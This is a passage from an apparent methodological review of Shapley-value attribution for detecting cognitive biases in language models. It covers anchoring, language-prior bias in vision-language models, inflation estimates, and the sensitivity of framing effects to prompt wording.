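| Model | Rise in estimate (points) | Rise in attribution (nats) | Comparisons in which attribution fell |
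|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 24.3 | 1.24 | 1 |
| Phi-2 | 5.6 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4 | 0.34 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 10.6 | 0.13 | 3 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 21.4 | 0.02 | 4 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7.4 | −0.22 | 8 |

The estimate and the attribution moved in the same direction in 40 of the 60 comparisons. They disagreed most clearly for GPT-Neo-125M, whose estimate rose in every comparison while its attribution fell in eight out of ten.

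### From Shapley values to Banzhaf values

The first version of the paper described the attributions as exact Shapley values and as evidence of "internal reweighting". The revision describes them as exact Banzhaf values and makes no claims about internal mechanisms, since the experiment used only the models' inputs and outputs.

The Banzhaf value, unlike the Shapley value, gives every coalition equal weight. With four fields, the anchor field can join eight coalitions of the other three, so each counts for 1/8. The Shapley weights depend on how many fields are already present:

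| Fields already present | Number of coalitions | Shapley weight of each | Banzhaf weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The Shapley value therefore gives half of the total weight to two cases, the anchor on its own and the anchor added to an otherwise complete prompt. The Banzhaf value gives them a quarter.

The choice between Shapley and Banzhaf values can even change the sign of a result. If the anchor field adds 3 when it joins no fields or all three, and subtracts 1.5 in the six other cases, its Shapley value is +0.75 and its Banzhaf value is −0.375. Both are correct, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will misinterpret the result. Banzhaf values also don't generally add up to the total, as in the three-word TokenSHAP example. That matters less in this experiment because it compares one field's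 contribution under two anchors and doesn't divide a total among the four fields.

### Why the two measures can disagree

Prompts without the anchor field are the same whether the anchor is high or low. When we subtract one attribution from the other, those prompts cancel out, which leaves

rise in attribution = 1/8 × Σ ( log-probability with high anchor − log-probability with low anchor ).

The sum runs over the eight prompts that include the anchor field, and the result is averaged over the 101 candidate answers. Seven of these prompts are fragments of the eighth, the full prompt, which is also the source of the behavioural measure.

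The behavioural measure depends on which answers gain probability relative to the others. The attribution depends on whether the answers gain probability on average. If every candidate's log-probability rises by the same amount, the attribution rises too, but the estimate stays the same because the rescaling removes the increase. The measures can also move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with only three candidates:

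| Candidate answer | Probability with low anchor | Probability with high anchor | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.005 | −1.39 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.69 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The expected estimate rises from 40 to 60, because 90 now has half of the candidates' combined probability instead of a quarter. But the average log-probability falls by 0.69, because the model has become less likely to give any of the three answers. If the fragments of the prompt behave the same way, the attribution also falls by 0.69. Something like this may have happened with GPT-Neo-125M, in which case its negative attributions aren't evidence against anchoring.

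The average also gives every candidate the same weight, however unlikely it is. With anchors of 30 and 85, Llama-2-7B estimated the percentage of UN members that belong to the European Union at 31 and 84. A few likely answers near the anchors must account for most of that shift, but the attribution, which fell by 0.42, mostly reflects the other candidates. In all ten comparisons, Llama's estimate after the high anchor was within 6 points of the anchor. The model may be repeating a number from its prompt, and neither measure can distinguish this from the anchor raising the model's own judgement.

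The test would be fairer if the payoff matched the bias. If the payoff were the expected estimate, the rise in attribution would be the average rise in the estimate over the eight prompts. It could differ from the behavioural measure only if the model responded differently to the fragments than to the full prompt. Agreement would be easier to interpret, but less surprising because the two measures would both include the full prompt.

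### Tests and a combined score

The largest shift in the experiment, Llama's 53 points, is not statistically significant by the paper's main test, while a shift of 1.5 points in Phi-2 is significant at the 1 per cent level. This is possible because the test measures whether the 101 log-probabilities changed on average, not how far the estimate shifted. A large change in a few answers may therefore fail the test, even though a small change in the same direction across most answers passes easily.

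The test also treats the 101 changes as independent observations, although they all come from one model and one pair of prompts. Answers such as 41 and 42 will often gain or lose probability together. Valencia-Clavijo notes that testing answer by answer gives high statistical power, but some of that power comes from counting much the same evidence repeatedly. Two further tests of the same 101 changes share this weakness. The consistency across questions is more convincing evidence, although there are only five questions.

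Valencia-Clavijo combines the behavioural and attributional results into an Anchoring Bias Sensitivity Score. Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B have the highest scores, and GPT-Neo-125M has a negative one. The top three models also have the three largest average rises in attribution, but not the three largest shifts in their estimates. Phi-2's estimates had the smallest average shift of any model. Falcon-RW-1B's moved almost four times as far, but its score is in the lower half.

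The paper's discussion describes the three lower-scoring models as comparatively resistant to anchoring and suggests that this may be because they are smaller. Falcon's estimates don't support this. The revised abstract more accurately states that models with poor agreement between the two measures sometimes had substantial behavioural shifts. A single score hides this disagreement, so reporting the two results separately is more informative.

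### Models that answer without looking

In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), Nicholas Mesa-Cucalon, Yinong Oliver Wang and colleagues chose a payoff that measures the bias itself. They study vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Such a model may say a banana is yellow when the picture shows a green one, because bananas in its training text were usually yellow.

The players are the words or word-parts of the question and square regions of the image. The payoff compares the model's answer with its text-only answer, the one it gives without the image. If P is the text-only distribution over the possible answers, P_S the distribution when only coalition S is present, and P_∅ the distribution when no players are present, then

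v(S) = KL(P ‖ P_∅) − KL(P ‖ P_S).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. v(S) is positive when the coalition moves the answer closer to the text-only one and negative when it moves the answer further away. Computing the payoff doesn't require knowing the right answer.

Suppose the question is whether the banana is yellow, and treat the whole question and the whole image as two players. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 from the question alone, 0.5 from the image alone, 0.5 from neither and 0.2 from both. The payoffs are 0.37 for the question, 0 for the image and −0.78 for both, which gives Shapley values of −0.20 for the question and −0.57 for the image. The question's value is negative even though the question alone raises the probability of "yes", because the image affects the answer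 only when the question is present, and the two players share the credit for that joint effect.

To get one score per answer, called LPB for "language prior bias", Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues average the credits of the text players and of the image players separately. They then compute

LPB = text average − [ ln(1 + e^(−image average)) − ln 2 ].

When the credits are small, this is close to the text average plus half the image average. A high score means the answer stayed close to the text-only answer.

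### Checking the score against errors

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared the score with whether the answers were correct. They tested nine models on 842 true-or-false statements about pictures that contradict common sense. Accuracy was 96 per cent in the tenth of answers with the lowest scores and 15 per cent in the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 83.5 per cent of the time.

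This is an outside check, because the score doesn't use the correct answers. But the benchmark makes a strong result likely. Its pictures contradict common sense, so the text-only answer is usually wrong. There are only two possible answers, so a model that moves far enough from the text-only answer is usually right. In a smaller test with one model, the score predicted errors almost as well when the payoff used the correct answer instead of the text-only answer (0.990 compared with 0.991, where 1 is perfect).

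On two sets of more ordinary questions, the score predicted Qwen3-VL-8B's errors much less well, at 0.631 and 0.640, where guessing would give 0.5. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues expected this, since many of those errors have other causes. They also warn that a high score can be appropriate. For example, a model asked what colour people associate with stop signs should answer from its knowledge of language. The score therefore measures reliance on the text, and whether that reliance is a bias depends on the question.

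Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues remove players, here words and image regions, by hiding them from the model's attention. Five other removal methods, including blurring or blacking out regions, changed the level of the scores but ranked 100 answers in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.947.

### Seq2SHAP

Estimating these credits with Kernel SHAP takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the model for each answer. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues built a faster estimator called Seq2SHAP. Like FastSHAP, it uses a separate trained network to produce the credits directly, but it can handle questions and images of different lengths. The network's inputs are the vision-language model's internal activity for each token, taken halfway through the model's layers, and a number measuring how far the full answer is from the text-only one. The network was trained on Kernel SHAP estimates,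 each based on 512 coalitions.

Seq2SHAP takes 0.13 seconds per answer, compared with 23.4 seconds for Kernel SHAP with 1,500 coalitions. The LPB scores from the two methods correlate at about 0.99 on both datasets. This is good evidence that Seq2SHAP approximates the overall score well, but weaker evidence that it credits individual words correctly, because errors can cancel out in the averages. Kernel SHAP with only 200 coalitions was slightly more accurate than Seq2SHAP and took 3.3 seconds. Preparing Seq2SHAP's training data took about five million runs of the vision-language model, as many as Kernel SHAP would need for over 3,000 answers at 1,500 coalitions each.

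### Changing the score to change the answers

A stronger check is to lower the score deliberately and see whether the answers improve. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues trained eight models further on ordinary yes-or-no questions, with a penalty for high LPB. On the benchmark of strange pictures, these models were on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate than models trained the same way without the penalty. Seven of the eight improved.

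Unlike a correlation, the gain shows that lowering the score changes how the models answer. However, the test again rewards moving away from the text-only answer. Checking whether the training made the models better at using images in general would also require their accuracy on questions where common sense gives the right answer.

In another experiment, GPT-5.4 mini generated short instructions to put before a question, such as a request to describe the scene like a witness. Its input included only past instructions and their LPB scores, not the images, questions or correct answers. For 374 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B had answered incorrectly, the researchers kept the instruction with the lowest score. This corrected 30.2 per cent of the answers, compared with 1.9 per cent for a fixed, neutral instruction.

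That comparison favors the method, because changing a wrong answer to a true-or-false question always makes it right, and the search tried many instructions while the control tried one. Choosing at random from the same instructions would have been a better control. Running the search on correctly answered questions would also have shown how many right answers it makes wrong.

### Food prices and the rate of inflation

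Households tend to pay too much attention to food prices when they estimate inflation, the rate at which prices in general are rising. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), Anesti, Hill and Joseph of the Bank of England tested whether GPT-3.5 does the same. Unlike some judgements, this one has a standard for how much each piece of information should count, which they used in the study.

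They asked the model to answer the Bank's survey of inflation attitudes as each of thousands of real respondents. The prompt described the respondent by characteristics such as age, income and housing, and also gave recent price rises for food, restaurants, energy and everything else. These figures came from the surge in British inflation in late 2022 and early 2023, which the model couldn't have known about because its training data ended in September 2021.

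The Shapley values are computed for three players: food and restaurants together, energy, and everything else. When a player is absent, the prompt gives its inflation rate as zero, which avoids the broken sentences that result from deleting words. With three players, each simulated person needs only eight versions of the prompt.

Anesti and colleagues compare the credits with official statistics. Each component's contribution to overall inflation is roughly its own inflation rate times its share of household spending. The fourth column below uses this to show how much each component should count, for the prices in the February 2023 survey.

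| Component | Inflation rate in the prompt | Share of spending | Contribution to inflation (points) | Shapley value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 17% and 9.8% | 17% | 2.4 | 6.18 |
| Energy | 88% | 4% | 3.6 | 2.79 |
| Everything else | 5% | 79% | 3.9 | 1.76 |

Food and restaurants have more than twice the influence they should, and everything else has less than half. By the efficiency property, the credits should add up to 11.73, which is the model's average answer of 11.80 per cent minus the 0.07 the paper gives for the prompt with every rate at zero. The paper prints that total, but the three credits add up to 10.73, so there is probably a misprint. Adding the missing point to any one of them would still leave food with too much influence and everything else with too little.

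Direct tests support the finding about food. When Anesti and colleagues varied one component at a time, the model's answer rose by 0.68 points for each extra point of food and restaurant inflation, four times what that component's share of spending justifies. When inflation in everything else was above 2 per cent, the answer rose by 0.77 points for each extra point, almost exactly what its share justifies. Below 2 per cent, the model hardly responded. The Shapley value shows that this second component had too little influence overall, but not that the shortfall comes from the first two points of inflation.

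Changing one component at a time also misses interactions between components. Changing energy alone raised the answer by 1.74 points, but its Shapley value is 2.79, so energy seems to have more influence when other prices are also rising quickly. The survey's format may affect these interactions. Its highest option is "more than 15%", which Anesti and colleagues count as 15.5, so further bad news cannot raise an answer that is already at that limit.

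The comparison with people is weaker because nobody can give a survey respondent all eight versions of the question. Anesti and colleagues instead fitted regressions to past surveys and price data. A one-point rise in food and restaurant inflation went with a rise of 0.30 to 0.32 points in households' average perception of inflation in each of the three periods they used. This is nearly twice the share of spending that goes to food and restaurants, so people also seem to overreact to food prices, though less than GPT-3.5 does. The estimates for energy and everything else changed too much between periods to support a comparison.

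The resemblance also doesn't extend to individuals. In the February 2023 survey, the correlation between GPT-3.5's answers and those of the people it was simulating was only 0.03. For example, older respondents perceived much higher inflation than the youngest group did, but the model gave slightly lower figures for most older groups than for the youngest.

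## Does a bias found in one prompt survive a change of wording?

CBEval tested for framing with one prompt about profits and one about losses. A difference between two prompts is hard to interpret if the model's answers also change with irrelevant details of wording and layout. Mohammadi (2024), in *Explaining Large Language Models Decisions Using Shapley Values*, called this dependence token noise and used Shapley values to measure it. The working paper first appeared in March 2024, and Mohammadi rewrote it in November 2026 with new experiments and more cautious claims.

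In the rewritten version, inserting invisible characters after a question about two flights raised the probability of one answer from 0.438 to 0.531. This switched the model's preferred flight, although the question would have looked the same to a reader. Blank lines, which a reader would see but ignore, lowered a probability from 0.915 to 0.593. These are changes of about 0.37 and 2.0 in log-odds.

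The effect also varies too much to subtract. In the 2024 version, Mohammadi added up to 200 line breaks to a similar question. The probability of choosing the more expensive flight rose above 0.6 at some counts and fell almost to zero at others, with no visible pattern.

### The claims of 2024

The 2024 experiments used three sizes of Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta. In the prompt, flight A cost $400 and took 7 hours, and flight B cost $600 and took 5. The players were 32 pieces of the prompt, and the payoff was the probability the model gave to flight A. An underscore replaced each absent piece. In the largest model, the word "flights" and the two occurrences of "Flight" got the most credit. The opening "The" got almost as much credit as the price of flight B. A slight rewording with the same meaning nearly doubled the probability of flight B.

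Mohammadi then tested for a framing effect by writing that flight B cost "only" $600, which made the models choose it more often. Replacing "Flight" with "Option" and "Costs" with "Priced at" cancelled the increase. Mohammadi concluded that the apparent framing effect was largely an artefact of token noise, and that Shapley values had helped to identify which words to change.

The first conclusion doesn't follow. Testing whether "only" still has an effect in the new wording requires running that wording with and without "only", and the paper gives no result for the version without it. The new wording may have lowered the probability of B by itself, which would hide the effect of "only" without removing it. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with the paper's own warning that a word's Shapley value doesn't predict what will happen if another word replaces it.

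### The edit game and the word game

The 2026 version uses four open models: Qwen 3.8 27B from Alibaba, Muse Glimmer from Meta, and Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B from Google. They answered 16 questions each about flights, hotels and smartphones. In the example used below, flight A costs $200 and takes 5 hours, and flight B costs $350 and takes 2 hours. The model replies with a letter, and the payoff is the log-odds of A against B, so a positive contribution favours A.

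Mohammadi divides the credit in two ways. In the edit game, the players are changes to the prompt:

1. Take the original prompt as the reference.
2. List ten edits that keep its meaning. For flights, four change words, such as "Flight" to "Option", and six change only spacing, line breaks or punctuation.
3. Add an eleventh player that changes the question, by switching the price of flight A between $200 and $350.
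4. Run the model on all 2,048 combinations of the eleven changes. The worth of a combination is its log-odds minus those of the original prompt.
5. Calculate the exact Shapley values.

Mohammadi left out edits that might change the meaning, such as replacing "do you prefer" with "would you choose".

In the word game, the players are the pieces of the original prompt:

1. Split the flight question into 49 pieces. Each price or travel time is one piece, and the others are words, punctuation marks and line breaks.
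2. Take as the reference a prompt in which underscores replace all the words and values, with the line breaks and separate punctuation marks deleted.
3. Estimate the Shapley values by restoring the pieces in 1,000 random orders.

Every prompt in the edit game is one that somebody might write. Nearly every prompt in the word game is a fragment.

In the edit game, the price had far more influence than any single edit. For flights, its median credit, ignoring sign, ranged from 1.5 for Muse to 9.7 for Gemma 12B. The largest median for an edit was 0.68, for Qwen, when "Reply with one" replaced "Answer with a single". The gap was smaller for the ten edits combined. The price's credit was typically 1.1 times the total size of their credits for Muse, 1.4 times for Qwen, and 3.4 and 4.2 times for the larger and smaller Gemma. These ratios depend partly on the number of edits included, since each new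 edit adds to the total.

### Three measures of the same word

The word game also gives two simpler measures. A piece's alone effect is the change in log-odds when it is the only piece restored to the masked prompt. Its left-out effect is the fall in the complete prompt's log-odds when that piece is masked. The table shows all three measures for five pieces of the example question, with Muse as the model.

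| Piece | Shapley value | Alone effect | Left-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" (flight A) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" (flight A) | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (flight B) | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (flight B) | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "B:" (label) | −0.95 | −3.88 | −1.75 |

As expected, the left-out effects of both prices favour A, the cheaper flight, and those of both times favour B, the faster one. Masking "$350", the price of flight B, lowers the log-odds of A by 1.50, which divides the odds by about 4.5. Yet the Shapley value of "$350" is −0.03, with a standard error of 0.02. Someone who saw only the Shapley value would conclude that Muse ignores this price.

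The two figures differ because "$350" is the last of the 49 pieces to join in only one of every 49 orders, so the left-out effect contributes 1.50/49, or 0.03, to the Shapley value. The rest of that value comes from prompts missing at least one other piece, and often missing the words that show what "$350" refers to. The left-out effect has a weakness too, because masking the price also leaves an odd question, about a flight with no stated price.

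The disagreement is common in the word game. For Muse's flight questions, a piece's Shapley value had the same sign as its left-out effect about 70 per cent of the time. Shapley values had a rank correlation of 0.48 with left-out effects and 0.20 with alone effects. In the edit game these correlations were 0.73 and 0.81, so the choice of measure matters less there. Mohammadi now recommends reading Shapley values alongside the two simpler effects.

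### "Only" in 1,024 wordings

The new framing test fills the gap in the 2024 one. Each of the ten edits can be present or absent, which gives 1,024 wordings of the same question. Mohammadi ran every wording with and without a framing phrase, either "only", now placed before the lower price, or "as much as", placed before the higher price. One might expect either phrase to make the cheaper flight more attractive.

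In the original wording of the example question, "only" raised Muse's log-odds of choosing the cheaper flight by 0.38, as expected. That is about as much as the invisible characters moved the answer in the earlier example. But across all 1,024 wordings, "only" raised the cheaper flight's probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. The average change in log-odds was −0.01. A researcher who tested one of these wordings at random would have had a 34 per cent chance of finding the expected effect and a 42 per cent chance of finding the opposite.

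The table shows all four models' results on this question. Positive numbers favour the cheaper flight. The third column gives the phrase's Shapley value in a word game on the original wording.

| Phrase and model | Effect in original wording | Shapley value in word game | Wordings: lowered | Unchanged | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "only", Qwen | −0.38 | −0.04 | 334 | 557 | 133 |
| "only", Muse | 0.38 | 0.07 | 429 | 248 | 347 |
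| "only", Gemma 31B | −3.44 | 0.09 | 1,021 | 0 | 3 |
| "only", Gemma 12B | −1.00 | 0.31 | 994 | 7 | 23 |
| "as much as", Qwen | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0 | 36 | 988 |
| "as much as", Muse | −0.63 | −0.02 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| "as much as", Gemma 31B | −2.88 | 0.32 | 991 | 2 | 31 |
| "as much as", Gemma 12B | −1.75 | 0.47 | 1,001 | 2 | 21 |

Muse's response to "only" is therefore not typical. In six of the eight rows, the effect kept its direction in at least 96 per cent of the wordings, so models can respond consistently to a framing phrase. In five of those six, however, the phrase made the model less likely to choose the cheaper flight, which isn't the effect the phrases were supposed to produce. A researcher who tested only whether the answer changed would miss this difference.

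The phrases may also change the meaning a little. "Costs as much as $350" can mean that the price is surprisingly high or at most $350. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) makes the general point that if two wordings can legitimately be read differently, different answers aren't evidence of failure. Comparing gain and loss descriptions with exactly complementary probabilities is a cleaner test of framing than using either phrase.

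The third column bears on whether a Shapley value can corroborate a bias. Adding "only" to the complete question moved Gemma 12B away from the cheaper flight, in the original wording and in 994 of the 1,024 wordings. Yet "only" has a Shapley value of 0.31, almost eight standard errors above zero, which a researcher could take as confirmation that the word draws the model towards the cheaper flight. The Shapley value is a correct average, but nearly all of it comes from fragments of the question in which the model responds to "only" differently. The small standard error shows only that Mohammadi sampled enough orders to estimate that average precisely.

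A single wording can also exaggerate an effect that exists on average. In the mirrored version of the example question, where flight A is the fast, expensive one, "as much as" moved Gemma 31B's log-odds by 12.6 towards the expensive flight. The average shift over all wordings was 2.6, and 243 of them produced a shift in the opposite direction.

A bias shown on one prompt, as in CBEval's stock test, is thus only one of a range of possible results, and its size and direction both remain uncertain until someone tries other wordings. Even a bias that persists across all 1,024 wordings has passed only a modest test, because they recombine the same ten edits, only four of which change any words. They are therefore much more alike than 1,024 independently written questions would be.

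### How numerical precision limits small effects

Many of these effects are small enough for rounding errors to matter, because the models store their numbers with only 16 bits. Mohammadi measured how much the score for the same prompt varied with technical details, such as which other prompts were being processed at the same time. It varied by less than a millionth for Muse and the two Gemma models, but by as much as 0.31 log-odds for Qwen.

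Mohammadi therefore counts any framing effect of up to 0.31 in Qwen as no change, which partly explains the 557 unchanged wordings in the table. Qwen's effect of −0.38 in the original wording just exceeds the limit. Of the ten flight edits, only two had a median credit above 0.31 for Qwen. An average over many runs can be more accurate than a single score, but not if the same error affects many of the stored scores.

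Repeatable scores can still be coarse, and at least 95 per cent of Muse's scores in the flight word games were multiples of 1/16. The effect of "only" in the original wording, 0.38, is six steps of that size, while the average effect, −0.01, is much less than one step. This coarseness also helps explain why an added word left the log-odds exactly unchanged in 248 wordings.

Sampling adds a separate error in the word game. When Mohammadi extended one of Qwen's games from 1,000 sampled orders to 10,000, the largest change in any credit was 0.063. A change of that size is negligible for a credit close to 1, but larger than many of the credits in the game.

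Log-odds also don't show how likely the model is to give either answer. For one of the 48 questions, Gemma 12B put only 5.4 per cent of its probability on "A" and "B" combined, so the log-odds compared two answers that the model would seldom begin its reply with. This was unusual, as the model's median was over 99.9 per cent.

### How much of the credit goes to the products?

Mohammadi summarises a word game in one number, the attribute share. This is the sum of the absolute Shapley values of the two prices and two travel times, divided by the same sum for all 49 pieces. The median share for flights was 8.6 per cent for Muse, 19.1 for Qwen, 26.3 for Gemma 12B and 37.7 for Gemma 31B. In all four models and all three product categories, most of the credit went to something other than the products' attributes.

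The attributes' share of the credit is low partly because only four of the 49 pieces are attributes. If all the pieces had equal credit, the share would be 4/49, or 8.2 per cent. If each attribute had ten times the credit of every other piece, the share would still be just 47 per cent. Gemma 31B's share of 37.7 per cent means that its average attribute credit was nearly seven times the average for the other pieces. Muse's share is about what equal credits would produce.

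A model with a low share can still choose well. In ten of the flight questions, one flight was no worse than the other on price or time and better on at least one, and all four models preferred it every time. Even Muse, which had the lowest share, always gave the better flight odds of at least about 11 to 1.

Ordinary words can receive credit because they make the numbers understandable. If a model responds to "$200" only when "costs" is also present, the two get equal credit, even though the model is doing what it should. The 2024 version treated a large credit for such words as a sign of trouble, but the 2026 version accepts that they can help communicate the task.

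A high share would not guarantee a stable answer either, because the word game never runs the model on a reworded question. The price could get all the credit and the model could still change its answer when "Option" replaces "Flight". Mohammadi tested whether edits to the words with the most credit had the largest effects, and found median rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.27, depending on the model. Word credits are therefore a poor guide to which words to change, although the 2024 version proposed this as one of their uses.

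### Changing the rules of the word game

Mohammadi recalculated Qwen's attribute share for the 16 flight questions under different rules.

| Version of the word game | Median attribute share |
|---|---|
| 49 pieces, underscores, log-odds | 19.1% |
| Absent pieces deleted | 24.6% |
| Absent pieces replaced by random tokens (five versions) | 19.4–23.3% |
| Payoff is the probability of A | 16.4% |
| Payoff is the log-probability of A | 24.2% |
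| Pieces grouped into ten phrases | 40.8% |
| Four attribute values, and everything else as one player | 64.7% |

Changing the placeholder or the scale moves the share by no more than about five percentage points. The credits of individual pieces are less stable. Replacing underscores with another placeholder reversed the sign of 25 to 29 per cent of them, although some of these credits were probably already close to zero.

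Grouping the words matters much more. When ten phrases are the players, the phrase for a price includes "costs" as well as the number, so the credit for "costs" counts as credit for an attribute. With only five players, the other 45 pieces get one combined credit, within which positive and negative contributions can cancel. Grouping also changes how the players divide the credit for joint effects. Mohammadi constructs an example in which grouping lowers the share, so it doesn't always raise it.

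The model, the questions and the answers are the same in every row. The products' share of the credit can still be a fifth or almost two-thirds, depending on the game, so a share has little meaning without a description of the players.

### Adding a persona

Researchers who use models to simulate customers often begin with a persona, a description of the customer. Mohammadi tried a generic persona ("You are a consumer"), a budget shopper who compares prices, and a detailed version that also gave the shopper's age, job and travel habits.

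The personas raised the attribute share in all four models. The table compares results without a persona to results with the budget-shopper persona. It also gives the persona's own share of the credit and the model's willingness to pay for each hour of travel time saved. Mohammadi estimates willingness to pay by regressing the log-odds on the differences in price and time.

| Model | Attribute share: none | Budget shopper | Persona's share of credit | Dollars per hour: none | Budget shopper |
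|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 19.1% | 29.7% | 5.6% | 55 | 31 |
| Muse | 8.6% | 11.1% | 1.8% | 61 | 46 |
| Gemma 31B | 37.7% | 45.5% | 5.8% | 51 | 25 |
| Gemma 12B | 26.3% | 40.8% | 7.0% | 51 | 25 |

The two sentences about the budget shopper got at most 7 per cent of the credit, yet they reduced willingness to pay by 24 to 51 per cent. The persona affects the answer largely by changing how much weight the model gives to prices, so its effect can be large even when its share of the credit is small. The extra details in the longest persona made little further difference to the attribute share, which was then between 11.9 and 49.2 per cent.

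A persona changes the question, so its effect isn't token noise, and a budget shopper should be less willing to pay for speed. But for Muse, token noise had a larger effect than the budget persona. Without a persona, Muse's estimated willingness to pay ranged from $47 to $86 an hour across the ten edits, a range of $39, while the budget persona reduced it by $14. The other three models' estimates stayed between $44 and $65 across the different wordings.

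### Other tests of wording

Several recent studies have varied the wording of bias tests more widely but did not use Shapley values. Their results are mixed, as one would expect from the framing table.

If a model draws its answers at random, its answer may change by chance when a question is reworded. *BiAxisBias* (2026) controls for this. Across five equivalent questions, the answer changed at least once for 17.1 per cent of 1,600 pairs of a model and a statement. On a smaller set, the paper compared three wordings at a time with three runs of an identical prompt. The answers changed in 10.5 per cent of cases with different wordings and in 6.3 per cent with the same one. Wording had an effect, but chance accounted for more than half of the apparent sensitivity to it. Mohammadi avoids this problem by reading the probabilities directly.

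The effect of gain-loss framing has survived at least one change of wording. Zhang and colleagues still found it in conversational rewrites of 32 scenarios, which they used to compare the effect with the variation between repeated runs, so it doesn't depend on the fixed wording of their main test. They tested only one rewrite per scenario, so the check doesn't show how much the effect varies with wording. Expressing the probabilities in one standard form reduced changes of advice from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent, which is good evidence that the models were responding to how the prompt expressed the probability.

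*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports another bias that kept its direction. In the study, models reconsidered moral dilemmas after supposing that one of the people involved was of a particular race or gender. Their answers shifted against that person more often than in the person's favour. The same imbalance appeared in 16 of the 18 combinations of six models and three new wordings of the question, although its size varied.

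A researcher can also build variation into the test from the start. For *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), researchers wrote 20 to 40 scenarios by hand for each bias and expanded them automatically into 500 to 1,000 prompts. These prompts cover much more varied situations than the 1,024 flight questions, but they make it harder to tell which change of wording caused a difference.

Better models may still be sensitive to wording, but less so. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should train models to be consistent, because even leading ones often give different answers to prompts with the same meaning. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples.

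Qin and colleagues measured sensitivity to prompt changes by breaking down a model's output into interactions between words. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, going from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

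Interactions changed even when the answer didn't. In the examples Qin and colleagues show, 60 to 80 per cent of the larger interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half in such cases. Shapley values divide up interactions of this kind, so an attribution for one wording may not hold for another even if the answer does. Some of these changes may matter little in practice, because the calculation, like SPEX's, relies on masked prompts.

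### What the audit costs

Mohammadi presents the two games as an audit for studies that use models in place of human respondents. The table shows how many model runs each step takes for one flight question.

| Step | Players | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each edit and the price change, one at a time | 11 | 12 |
| Word game with four attribute values and one pooled remainder | 5 | 32 |
| Word game with ten phrases | 10 | 1,024 |
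| Edit game | 11 | 2,048 |
| Framing phrase, with and without, in every wording | 11 | 2,048 |
| Word game with 49 pieces and 1,000 orders | 49 | 50,000 |

The step that needs the least computation tests whether the choice changes when someone rewords the prompt, which is the most practical question. The step that needs the most computation gave a credit with the wrong sign for the effect of "only" on Gemma 12B. The 2024 version called for researchers to make Shapley values standard practice, like confidence intervals. The 2026 version recommends that they report the effects of single wording changes, and add Shapley values when they want to know how much each part of the prompt contributes to the choice. It also suggests auditing a sample of a study's questions and stating how the researchers chose the sample.

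Even with short questions and one-letter answers, the full set of experiments took about 25.5 million runs. Mohammadi turned off the models' written reasoning, or set it to the lowest level, to read the probabilities of "A" and "B" immediately. If a model reasons first, its final answer depends on which reasoning it happens to write, so the payoff for each combination would be an average over many samples. This would multiply the number of runs needed for every step in the table.

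## Can Shapley values show how a model reasons?

The models in Mohammadi's experiments replied with a single letter, so the experiments could show which words affected a choice but not how the model arrived at it. Evidence about a model can concern its behaviour (what it does, such as choosing another stock when the wording changes), its attributions (which inputs the output depends on) or its mechanism (the computation that turns the inputs into the output). Shaikh and colleagues drew conclusions about "cognitive reasoning" from answers and attributions alone, while the revised anchoring study makes no claims about mechanisms.

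### Two procedures with identical credits

Suppose that a program has to estimate a percentage. It receives an anchor of 65 and a clue that points to 25, and it could combine them in either of these ways:

- It starts at the anchor and moves halfway towards the clue's figure.
- It treats the two numbers as equally reliable and takes their average.

The first procedure resembles Tversky and Kahneman's explanation of anchoring, in which people start from the anchor and adjust too little. The second is a sensible way to use two equally good sources. The Shapley calculation uses 50 in place of an absent number.

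| Numbers present | Start at the anchor and adjust | Take the average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| Anchor only | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Clue only | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Both | 45 | 45 |

With either procedure, the credits are +7.5 for the anchor and −12.5 for the clue. The procedures also give the same answer as each other for every other pair of numbers, so no method that uses only inputs and outputs can tell them apart. They differ in their intermediate results. The first makes a provisional estimate of 65 and then adjusts it, while the second adds the numbers to get 90 and halves the total.

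When a model writes a chain of thought before its answer, the text may include some of its intermediate results. If the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer, researchers can change those results and see what happens.

### Numbers in a chain of thought

*Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, a 2023 post on the LessWrong forum, begins with a test that does not use Shapley values. GPT-4 solved school-level maths problems in writing. In each correct solution, the author changed one randomly chosen number by up to 3, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. A model that relied on the written number should nearly always get the answer wrong. GPT-4 still got the right answer 68 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 33 per cent. On problems that GPT-4 could solve only by writing out its reasoning, it still got the right answer 65 per cent of the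 time.

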